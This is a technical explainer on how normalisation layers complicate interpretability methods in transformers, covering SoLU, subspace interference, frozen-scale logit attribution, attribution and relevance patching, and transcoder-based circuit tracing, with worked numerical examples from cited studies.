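In 2022, the interaction between activation size and LayerNorm complicated an attempt to build more interpretable MLP layers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with a new activation function:

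SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x contains the pre-activations of all the layer's neurons and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large entries suppress small ones. A feature that activates one neuron strongly passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored performance. Elhage and colleagues later suspected that the LayerNorm did this partly by undoing SoLU's suppression. The three inputs below show how this could happen in a layer with four neurons.

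| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 1, −1) | (3.62, 0.05, 0.05, −0.01) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out pattern in the second row to about a sixth of the length of the first row's output. LayerNorm then gives both vectors the same length, which restores the spread-out pattern completely. In the third row, a strongly active neuron raises the normalisation scale, and the differences among the other three entries nearly disappear. A spread-out feature can therefore have a large effect on the model, but mainly when no single neuron is strongly active. Anyone who looks only at the activations before LayerNorm may overlook such a feature because its values are small.

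The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The division in softmax changes the activations that researchers inspect but has no effect on what the model computes.

Elhage and colleagues measured interpretability by looking at text on which a neuron fired strongly and spending one or two minutes looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share that seemed interpretable rose from about 35% with the ordinary activation function to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, with about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model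 with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may have come from the LayerNorm.

These ratings used the activations before the extra LayerNorm. One of the researchers also sorted about a thousand examples, from before and after that LayerNorm, for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples that did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning were much more common after the LayerNorm. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but the check was informal, was not blinded and covered only one neuron.

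In a small hackathon follow-up, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer SoLU model. They found no distinct group of neurons whose activations were small before the LayerNorm but whose removal after it greatly changed the loss. They also checked tokens on which the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm enlarged activations no more there than elsewhere. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for hidden features but that the question remained open. Their tests used few prompts, and removing one neuron at a time could easily miss a feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons.

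Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly. Researchers then moved on to decomposing the activations of models with ordinary activation functions, and in 2023 they trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a larger set of learned features, of which only a few are active at once. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron. This method can detect a feature that is spread over many neurons, so the model does not have to align features with neurons.

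### Interference between subspaces

The shared normalisation scale can also connect parts of the stream that a model would do better to keep separate. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, studied this in attention. Some heads attend to the previous token, for which they need only information about position. Suppose the stream is a sum of a position part and a token part that lie in separate subspaces. A projection P that keeps only the position part gives, after normalisation to length 1,

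P x/‖x‖ = x_pos / ‖x_pos + x_token‖.

The token part is gone from the numerator but still affects the denominator. If the position part is (3, 0) and the token part is (0, 4), the head reads a position signal of 0.6. If the token part is (0, 1) instead, the signal is 0.95, although the position is the same.

The subspaces can be fully independent only if the total length stays constant. Menary and colleagues showed that this requires each part to have a fixed length and the parts to be orthogonal. Each subspace then loses one degree of freedom, because length can no longer encode information in it.

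In attention, changing the lengths of the keys can change which token gets the highest score. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 9.5, shortening the first key by 3% and lengthening the second by 3% changes the scores to 9.70 and about 9.79, so the second token now has the higher score. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse when it happens in a head that concentrates on one token.

MLP layers have the same problem. If a neuron has a bias, a part of the residual stream orthogonal to its input weights can still switch it on or off by changing the normalisation scale.

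Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition to see how much this might matter. Vectors with lengths within 20% of the median received 90% of the attention, so the models had learned to keep length fairly steady. The researchers then added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values. At a noise level of 11%, about 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to another token. Noise of 1% in all layers at once cut accuracy by roughly 10%, mainly through its effect on heads that spread their attention.

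This measures how sensitive the models are to interference. Menary and colleagues did not observe interference directly, and they expect a trained model to keep it under control on familiar inputs. They also tried normalising the queries, keys and values themselves, which lets subspaces stay independent without fixed lengths. Accuracy was about the same on familiar problems (91.0% compared with 91.4%) but much lower on the hardest unfamiliar ones (46.8% compared with 66.7%), so removing this source of interference did not make the model more robust.

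A part of the stream affects the others more strongly when it makes up a larger share of the total length. If the stream consists of 100 orthogonal parts of length 1, removing one shortens it by only 0.5%. With four such parts, removing one shortens it by 13%. If one part has length 10 and 99 others have length 1, removing the large one shortens the stream by nearly 30%, which makes the signal from every other part about 42% stronger after normalisation.

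## Treating the normalisation scale as a constant when attributing logits

Because folding leaves the final LayerNorm's division in place, it is hard to determine how much one attention head or neuron contributed to a prediction. Most analysts fix the normalisation scale at its value from when the model ran, which makes the step from the residual stream to the logits linear.

### Frozen and recomputed scales

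Let r be the final residual stream at one position and c the output of one component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues define the component's direct effect as the change in the logits when c is subtracted from r and the normalisation is recomputed:

DE(c) = W_U LN(r) − W_U LN(r − c)

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates this effect using the recorded scale. With the linear parts of LayerNorm folded into the unembedding matrix W_U, and σ(r) for the scale, the estimate is

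DLA(c) = W_U c / σ(r)

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

DE(c) − DLA(c) = W_U (r − c) · (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c))

The error is large when the other components produce large logits or when removing c changes the scale a lot.

For example, suppose the stream has two entries, normalisation rescales it to length 1, and each entry of the result is the logit of one token. Two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so the logits are (0.6, 0.8). Without the first component, the stream is (0, 4) and the logits are (0, 1). The first component's direct effect is therefore (0.6, −0.2). It lowers the second logit by making the stream longer. DLA divides (3, 0) by 5 and gives (0.6, 0), which misses the effect on the second logit.

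The error can be as large as the estimate. If a component writes (1.5, 2), half of the stream (3, 4), removing it halves the stream's length without changing its direction. The logits do not change, so the component's direct effect is zero, but DLA attributes (0.3, 0.4) to it.

One advantage of DLA is that its values sum to the actual logits. The two components' estimates sum to (0.6, 0.8), whereas their direct effects, (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.8), sum to (0.2, 0.6). An analyst who wants to divide a logit into shares may therefore prefer DLA, even though a component's share is not the same as the effect of removing it.

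### How much the scale varies between tokens

Freezing is convenient partly because every component at a position has the same scale. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) relies on this when it ranks attention heads by a score that omits the final rescaling. This does not change the ranking within a generation step, but it distorts comparisons of score size across steps, because the scale differs between them.

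If the scale hardly varied, even those comparisons would be fairly safe. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured the length of the residual stream in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. These models use RMSNorm, so their normalisation scale is proportional to this length. Across 40 prompts, the standard deviation of the length was only 2.3% to 3.6% of its mean, averaged over layers.

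The length of a vector with d independent, normally distributed entries typically varies by about 1/√(2d) of its mean, because fluctuations in the entries largely cancel. For d = 4,096 this is 1.1%. Vector lengths in the models varied two to three times as much as this formula predicts, but the variation shrank with width at about the predicted rate.

These figures probably understate the variation in ordinary text. Guda measured only the last token of each prompt, and the prompts were questions with one-token answers, some of them rewordings of one another.

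Low variation between prompts also does not show that removing a component leaves the scale unchanged, because deleting the component's output can produce a stream of a length that no real prompt would give. It is better evidence about swaps, in which an analyst replaces a component's output with the same component's output on another prompt. If the stream has nearly the same length before and after the swap, freezing the scale introduces little error.

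### First tokens and massive activations

The first token is a clear exception. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the norm of its residual stream is nearly ten times that of other tokens. Most of the growth in this norm occurs in the attention layer of block 3, which raises it from about 500 to 3,600. If a LayerNorm were applied immediately afterwards, removing that layer's output would make every other contribution to the stream about seven times larger after normalisation.

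An analyst can still attribute a logit at the first position correctly by freezing each token's recorded scale. Using one average scale for every position would overstate contributions there almost tenfold. Baroni and colleagues excluded first tokens and end-of-text tokens when they computed a target for the residual stream's scale during fine-tuning, because both have unusually large scales in GPT-2 models.

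Much of this length comes from massive activations, single entries of the stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical entry. They usually occur at one token position, often the first, and barely change with the input. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, attribute the size of these activations to a balance between growth and weight decay during training.

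Growth in a token's activation scale does little harm when the model runs, because the next layer receives only the normalised vector. It matters more during training, because normalisation divides the gradient reaching a token by that token's scale. Many later positions attend to the first token, so their gradients accumulate there, and a large scale weakens them. The usual optimiser, AdamW, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a tiny but persistent gradient can keep increasing the weights behind a massive activation, while weight decay counteracts this growth.

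McClendon and colleagues tested the role of weight decay by continuing a training run from near the peak. The typical size of activations at the affected token kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. In separate runs with different amounts of weight decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak.

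Chance seems to determine which entries become massive. Three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their three largest entries in common. An analyst therefore cannot apply one model's list of outlier entries to another model.

Deleting a massive activation does not always change the scale much. In one experiment, zeroing the largest entry changed the token's scale by only about 5%, because several other entries were also large. The effect may be greater in fully trained Pythia models, where a few entries are much larger than the rest.

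### A test on attention heads

Baroni and colleagues measured how much DLA differs from the direct effect of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated the percentage error by dividing the average absolute difference between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average discrepancy | 95% confidence interval |
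|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| After fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, because a model that divides by a fixed number has no scale to recompute. The 49% is more surprising, because a single head usually makes up only a small part of the stream. But a small change in scale affects the logits from all the other components. Suppose the other components give the correct token a logit of 12, and removing one head shortens the stream by 0.5%. Their logit then rises by about 0.06. If DLA attributes 0.1 to the head, the head's direct effect is only 0.04.

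Part of the discrepancy may not affect the prediction, because Baroni and colleagues measured one token's logit rather than the difference between two. Unless the unembedding is centred, a change of scale can shift all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The percentage is also a ratio of two averages, so DLA is not necessarily off by half for every head or token.

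The test did not cover MLP neurons. A neuron usually contributes much less to the stream than a head does, but this does not make its frozen estimate more accurate in relative terms. For a small c, the direct effect is approximately

W_U (c − r (r·c)/‖r‖²) / σ(r)

Normalisation cancels the part of c that points along the residual stream, so the formula removes that part, but direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps it. The relative error therefore depends mainly on how c is aligned with the stream and the unembedding, and hardly on how small c is.

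If the component in the earlier example contributes a hundredth as much, (0.03, 0), to the stream (3, 4), DLA gives (0.006, 0), while the direct effect is about (0.0039, −0.0029). DLA still overstates the component's effect on the first logit by more than half.

Analysts can easily avoid this error at the final LayerNorm by subtracting the component from the recorded residual stream, normalising again and applying the unembedding, without rerunning any layer. Recomputing the scale at an earlier LayerNorm takes more compute, because every later layer then has to run again.

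### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect through all later layers, not just its direct effect on the logits. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. If f is the output measure and a the activation, the estimate is

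∇f(a_old) · (a_new − a_old)

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with activation patching results for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the most extreme case, the effect levelled off as the activation approached its new value, so the initial rate overstated the total.

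LayerNorm seemed a likely source of the gradient's error, because its derivative is zero along the direction of the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) on the old prompt and (0, 4) on the new one. Normalised to length 1, it changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The gradient at (4, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1). This includes the increase in the second entry but omits the decrease in the first, because a small decrease in the first entry does not change the normalised vector. Freezing the scale at 4 gives (−1, 1), which is exactly right because both streams have length 4.

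Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on 480 prompts for indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the right name. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to work badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and compared the totals for the model without LayerNorm and an ordinarily fine-tuned one.

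Removing LayerNorm did not help. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The remaining errors must come from the other nonlinear operations, the softmax in attention and the GELU in the MLP layers.

This does not prove that LayerNorm causes no error in the original model. Removing it also lets differences in the residual stream's norm reach the attention scores and the neurons, so the removal could have eliminated one source of error and enlarged another. The result also comes from a single task and the smallest GPT-2 model.

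### Relevance rules for normalisation

Researchers who trace predictions back to the input had already met the same problem. One method multiplies each input by its gradient and treats the product as the input's contribution. Ideally the contributions add up to the output, a property called conservation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that LayerNorm breaks conservation. Only a fraction ε/(Var(x) + ε) of the total passes back through the layer, where ε is LayerNorm's small constant, and they call this loss "relevance collapse". With ε at 0.00001 and a variance of 1, the fraction is about 0.001%.

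Whether the contributions of a layer's inputs add up to its output depends on how the layer responds to scale. By Euler's theorem, if multiplying a function's inputs by c multiplies its output by c^k, then the inputs times their gradients sum to k times the output. For a ReLU layer without biases, k is 1, so the contributions sum to the output, whereas for LayerNorm k is 0 (ignoring ε), so they sum to zero.

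The stream (3, 4) shows the difference between the methods. Each divides the second logit, 0.8, between the two components.

| Method | Component (3, 0) | Component (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Removal with the scale recomputed | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times component | −0.288 | 0.288 | 0 |

Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass, which changes the gradient but not the model's output. They call this the LN-rule, and it belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the modified layer is linear, so applying the rule takes only one extra instruction, which stops the gradient at the standard deviation.

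Other work passes relevance through normalisation unchanged. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents this as an approximation, but for RMSNorm it is equivalent to freezing the denominator. With the denominator frozen, each output entry is one input entry times a constant, so all its relevance returns to that input entry. The two rules differ for LayerNorm because it also subtracts the mean.

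Ali and colleagues also tested the LN-rule separately from a similar rule that freezes attention weights. They started with a blank input, revealed its parts in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the model's probability for the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the plain gradient method scored 0.847 out of a possible 1. Freezing attention raised this to 0.855, freezing the LayerNorm denominator raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The LN-rule alone beat both the plain gradient and the attention rule on all nine datasets, which covered text, images and molecules.

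### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to attribution patching in *RelP*. Their method, relevance patching, still multiplies the change in an activation by a backward signal, but it computes that signal by holding the LayerNorm denominators fixed and treating Φ(x) in GELU(x) = xΦ(x) as a constant. They correlated both methods' estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the same name-completion task.

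| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: relevance patching | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

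Relevance patching did better for the residual stream and MLP outputs in all eight models tested. The gains for attention outputs were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell from 0.979 to 0.962. The estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were still fairly poor.

Jafari and colleagues changed the treatment of LayerNorm and the activation function together, so their experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the LayerNorm change. They left the softmax gradient as it was, so the improvement cannot come from a better treatment of attention weights. Since removing LayerNorm did not help attribution patching in GPT-2 Small, the frozen activation function may account for much of the gain there. Testing each change separately would settle the question.

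### Frozen scales and MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used relevance patching to score individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the RMSNorm denominators, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor of the activation function as constants. With that factor held constant, each MLP layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. By Euler's theorem, the contributions would then add up to twice the output, so they halved the gradient through the multiplication.

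Arora and colleagues tested the frozen scores on the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. They used the scores to select about 200 neurons and set all the others to their average activations. The selected neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely. They ran this check on the original model, where the normalisation scales could change freely. The scores therefore selected neurons that mattered under real interventions, though the check does not show that each neuron's score was accurate.

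The method also did better than integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps between two activations and does not freeze the scale. On a benchmark that scores larger components (whole attention heads and MLP layers), it only tied with ordinary attribution patching.

Findings differ on how much the choice of method matters for neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored neurons in Pythia-1b with the LayerNorm mean and scale frozen. These scores and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both methods ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. The overlap in the top 50 is stronger evidence that the methods agree, because the study had used the frozen scores to choose which neurons to test for the circuit.

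Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared relevance patching with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, across five newer models and six tasks, and found much less agreement. For the same example, the two methods' rankings of heads and MLP layers had an average correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both.

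The Pythia study pooled its scores over 400 examples of one grammatical task, which would average out much of the noise in single examples. Li and Subramani scored each example separately and kept the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples. The methods also differ in how they treat activation functions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of freezing the denominator.

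## Tracing circuits through MLP layers with the scale held fixed

Attributing a logit to an MLP neuron does not explain why the neuron fired. Explaining that requires tracing backwards through a normalisation, whose scale depends on the whole residual stream, and then through earlier MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons that switch on and off separately. Freezing the scale makes the normalisation easy to trace through. For the MLP layers, analysts usually train a substitute whose parts are easier to follow.

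Sparse autoencoders alone do not give a general account of how an MLP layer connects features, because each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, and the link between a feature before the layer and one after it changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose we find, by patching on one prompt, that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. We would still not know whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish-surname feature always has this effect.

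### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer that learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from its input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly it fires. The feature writes its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the stream. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. For GPT-2 Small, each transcoder had 24,576 features, 32 for each dimension of the stream. One transcoder for Pythia-410M had about 44 active features per token.

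The encoder reads the stream linearly once the normalisation scale σ is fixed. An earlier feature i with decoder vector d_i therefore adds

(z_i / σ) · (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of a later feature j with encoder vector e_j. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, while z_i and σ come from the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues leave σ out of their main formula and restore it in an appendix as a constant, which they measure by comparing the stream's length before and after LayerNorm.

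For example, if the dot product is 0.5 and z_i is 6, the contribution is 1.5 when σ is 2 but 1 when σ is 3. As with logit attributions, σ affects comparisons between tokens but not the ranking of contributions on one token.

To build a circuit, the analyst works backwards:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the feature activations, attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Choose a target feature, compute what each earlier feature, attention head and embedding contributes to it, and keep the largest contributions.
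3. Repeat the calculation for each feature or head kept.
4. Merge the resulting paths into a graph.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits this way for randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small, without looking at the text that activated them. One feature's circuit led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that most strongly activated it confirmed the guess. In a separate blind comparison, they found transcoder features about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, with clear meanings for 41 of 50 and 38 of 50 respectively.

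They also revisited a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept the most variable features of one layer's transcoder and zeroed the rest. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match this. But performance fell sharply when they added the 24th feature, which, according to direct logit attribution (DLA), raised the logits of all the two-digit endings about equally.

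They suggest that this flat effect might explain the drop. However, their performance measure applies a softmax over the endings, which cancels any equal boost to all of them, so something else probably caused the drop. One candidate is a change in the final normalisation scale, which DLA holds fixed. A feature that increases the norm of the residual stream shrinks the logit differences that other components produce.

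### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for the first model and up to 30 million for the second. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

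The residual stream grows with depth, which is one reason to let features write to several layers. If the stream grows by 30% per layer, a vector written once falls to about 7% of its original share of the stream after ten layers, so the model has to keep writing any information that must stay visible. Ordinary transcoders represent each repetition as a separate feature, but a cross-layer transcoder can combine them into one. In one comparison, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

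The shorter path through a cross-layer transcoder can leave out computation that the model performs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not.

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" in three steps:

1. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
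2. Add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true output and the reconstruction, and treat it as a constant.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

On that prompt, the new model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The path from one feature to the next is linear, so the pre-activation of a feature t is a sum:

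h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of source s, and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The only remaining nonlinearity is the feature's activation function, JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Each term of the sum is an edge in an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits.

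The table shows a made-up feature with two source features, A and B, and an error term. It compares removing A with the scale frozen to removing A with the scale recomputed, assuming the removal lowers σ from 2 to 1.6.

| Source | Contribution before division | Edge, σ = 2 | A removed, σ frozen | A removed, σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
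| Error term | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Pre-activation | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

If the feature's threshold is 1.2, the frozen calculation predicts that removing A switches it off, but with the scale recomputed it stays on.

In one case study, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

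### How well the graphs predict interventions

The error terms guarantee an exact match on the original prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. A harder test leaves out the error terms and does not hold attention and normalisation fixed. In this test, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original model on half of the prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

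Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. The researchers point out that part of this agreement is almost automatic, because an intervention with attention frozen acts through the same linear weights as the graph and so nearly always confirms a direct connection. Only effects further along the chain really test the graph.

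In a broader comparison, they made the same changes to both models' internal states and followed the effects from layer to layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. The sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the gap in sizes between the two models. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 3 to a stream of length 4 lengthens the stream to 5. Normalising the stream to length 1 scales the added vector to 0.6, whereas dividing by the frozen 4 scales it to 0.75. A frozen scale therefore doesn't dampen a change that grows from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed in both models, so attention cannot explain the gap. But the gap was wider with larger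 dictionaries, even though the denominators were frozen at every dictionary size, so they are unlikely to be the only cause.

Frozen attention patterns limit the method more visibly. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the answer "B" to the letter's earlier appearance but did not show how the model identified the correct option.

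Tracing also stops at error terms, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the important step is one feature keeping another inactive.

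### Tracing neurons without a trained dictionary

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with 9 billion parameters. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the release of a library for producing attribution graphs on popular open models. The same approach works with a model's own neurons, although Ameisen and colleagues found neurons less interpretable than transcoder features. In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with relevance patching, and another group asked how many inputs a typical neuron needs.

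Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, fold LayerNorm's gain and bias into the weights, centre every vector that a component writes, and express a neuron's pre-activation as

(Σ_s c_s (w · u_s)) / σ + b

where component s has activation c_s and writes in the direction u_s. The components include earlier neurons, individual dimensions of the attention output, and embeddings. They score each neuron and attention dimension by (w · u_s)² times the variance of c_s/σ over sample text. A component scores highly if it points in a direction the neuron reads and varies a lot from token to token.

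One test of the scores was to keep a neuron's highest-scoring inputs and replace the others with their averages. With the top 5% of inputs kept, the result separated active from inactive neurons with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With a random 25% of inputs kept, the AUROC was about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

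Knittel and Pfister kept σ at its value from the unmodified run. The discarded inputs still affected the division by σ, so the test measures how sparse a neuron's linear inputs are rather than everything the neuron depends on. They also applied the selections to all neurons in all layers at once, so errors could build up. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed at moderate levels of sparsity. Their method's advantage over keeping the most variable components for every neuron shrank when fewer than about 5% to 10% of inputs were kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, 15% in the two larger ones and 15% to 25% in Qwen.

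### Calibrating on a single text

Circuit tracing takes its frozen values from the prompt it explains. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) instead takes softmax denominators from one sample text and reuses them for others. This makes it possible to find, from little more than the weights, neurons in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the general character of the surrounding text.

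The keys need an approximation because LayerNorm mixes token and position. If e is a token's embedding and p_i the embedding of position i, both centred, the key depends on (e + p_i)/‖e + p_i‖, in which the token affects how much the position counts. Writing n for the current position, Gibson replaces this with

(e + p_n)/‖e + p_n‖ + (p_i − p_n)/√(‖p_i‖² + C²)

where C is the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths. For a fixed n, the first term depends only on the token and the second only on its position. In the six heads that Gibson studied, the change typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different tokens.

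An attention score is now a sum of two parts, so its exponential is a product. The head's weight on position i becomes

pos_i · content_i / Σ_j pos_j · content_j

The factors pos_i describe how the head would spread its attention if all tokens were identical. They sum to 1, so the denominator is a weighted average of the content factors. If the head attends broadly and the content factors do not vary much, this average changes little between passages of the same kind.

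Gibson shows that, for independently drawn tokens, the size of the fluctuations in a head's denominator depends on the sum of the squared pos_i. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens has a sum of 0.02, while one that spreads it over two has 0.5, so the first head's denominator has a standard deviation about five times smaller. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes the six heads in this layer as broad, with attention that decays over about 50 tokens, and reports that together they act much like an unordered list of the tokens in that window.

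The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the current token as "the" and the position at the middle of the context window.
2. Record the six denominators on a calibration text with an average share of common words such as "the" and "of".
3. Treat the normalisation scale before the MLP layer as a constant too, since it varies little once the token and position are fixed.
4. Calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute to each neuron through the six heads.
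5. Select the neurons for which at least 20 tokens have a large contribution, positive or negative.

Gibson set the threshold to select at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. One of them, neuron 704, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "London" raise its pre-activation, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The calibration text does not need to contain any of these words, because it supplies only the denominators.

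The method works less well on text unlike the calibration text. Three of the heads favour common words to some degree, so their denominators depend on how many common words the text contains. Computer code gives unusual values for two of them. If a head's true denominator is 2.5 and its calibrated one is 2, the estimate overstates everything from that head by 25%. The six heads would then also have the wrong weights relative to one another.

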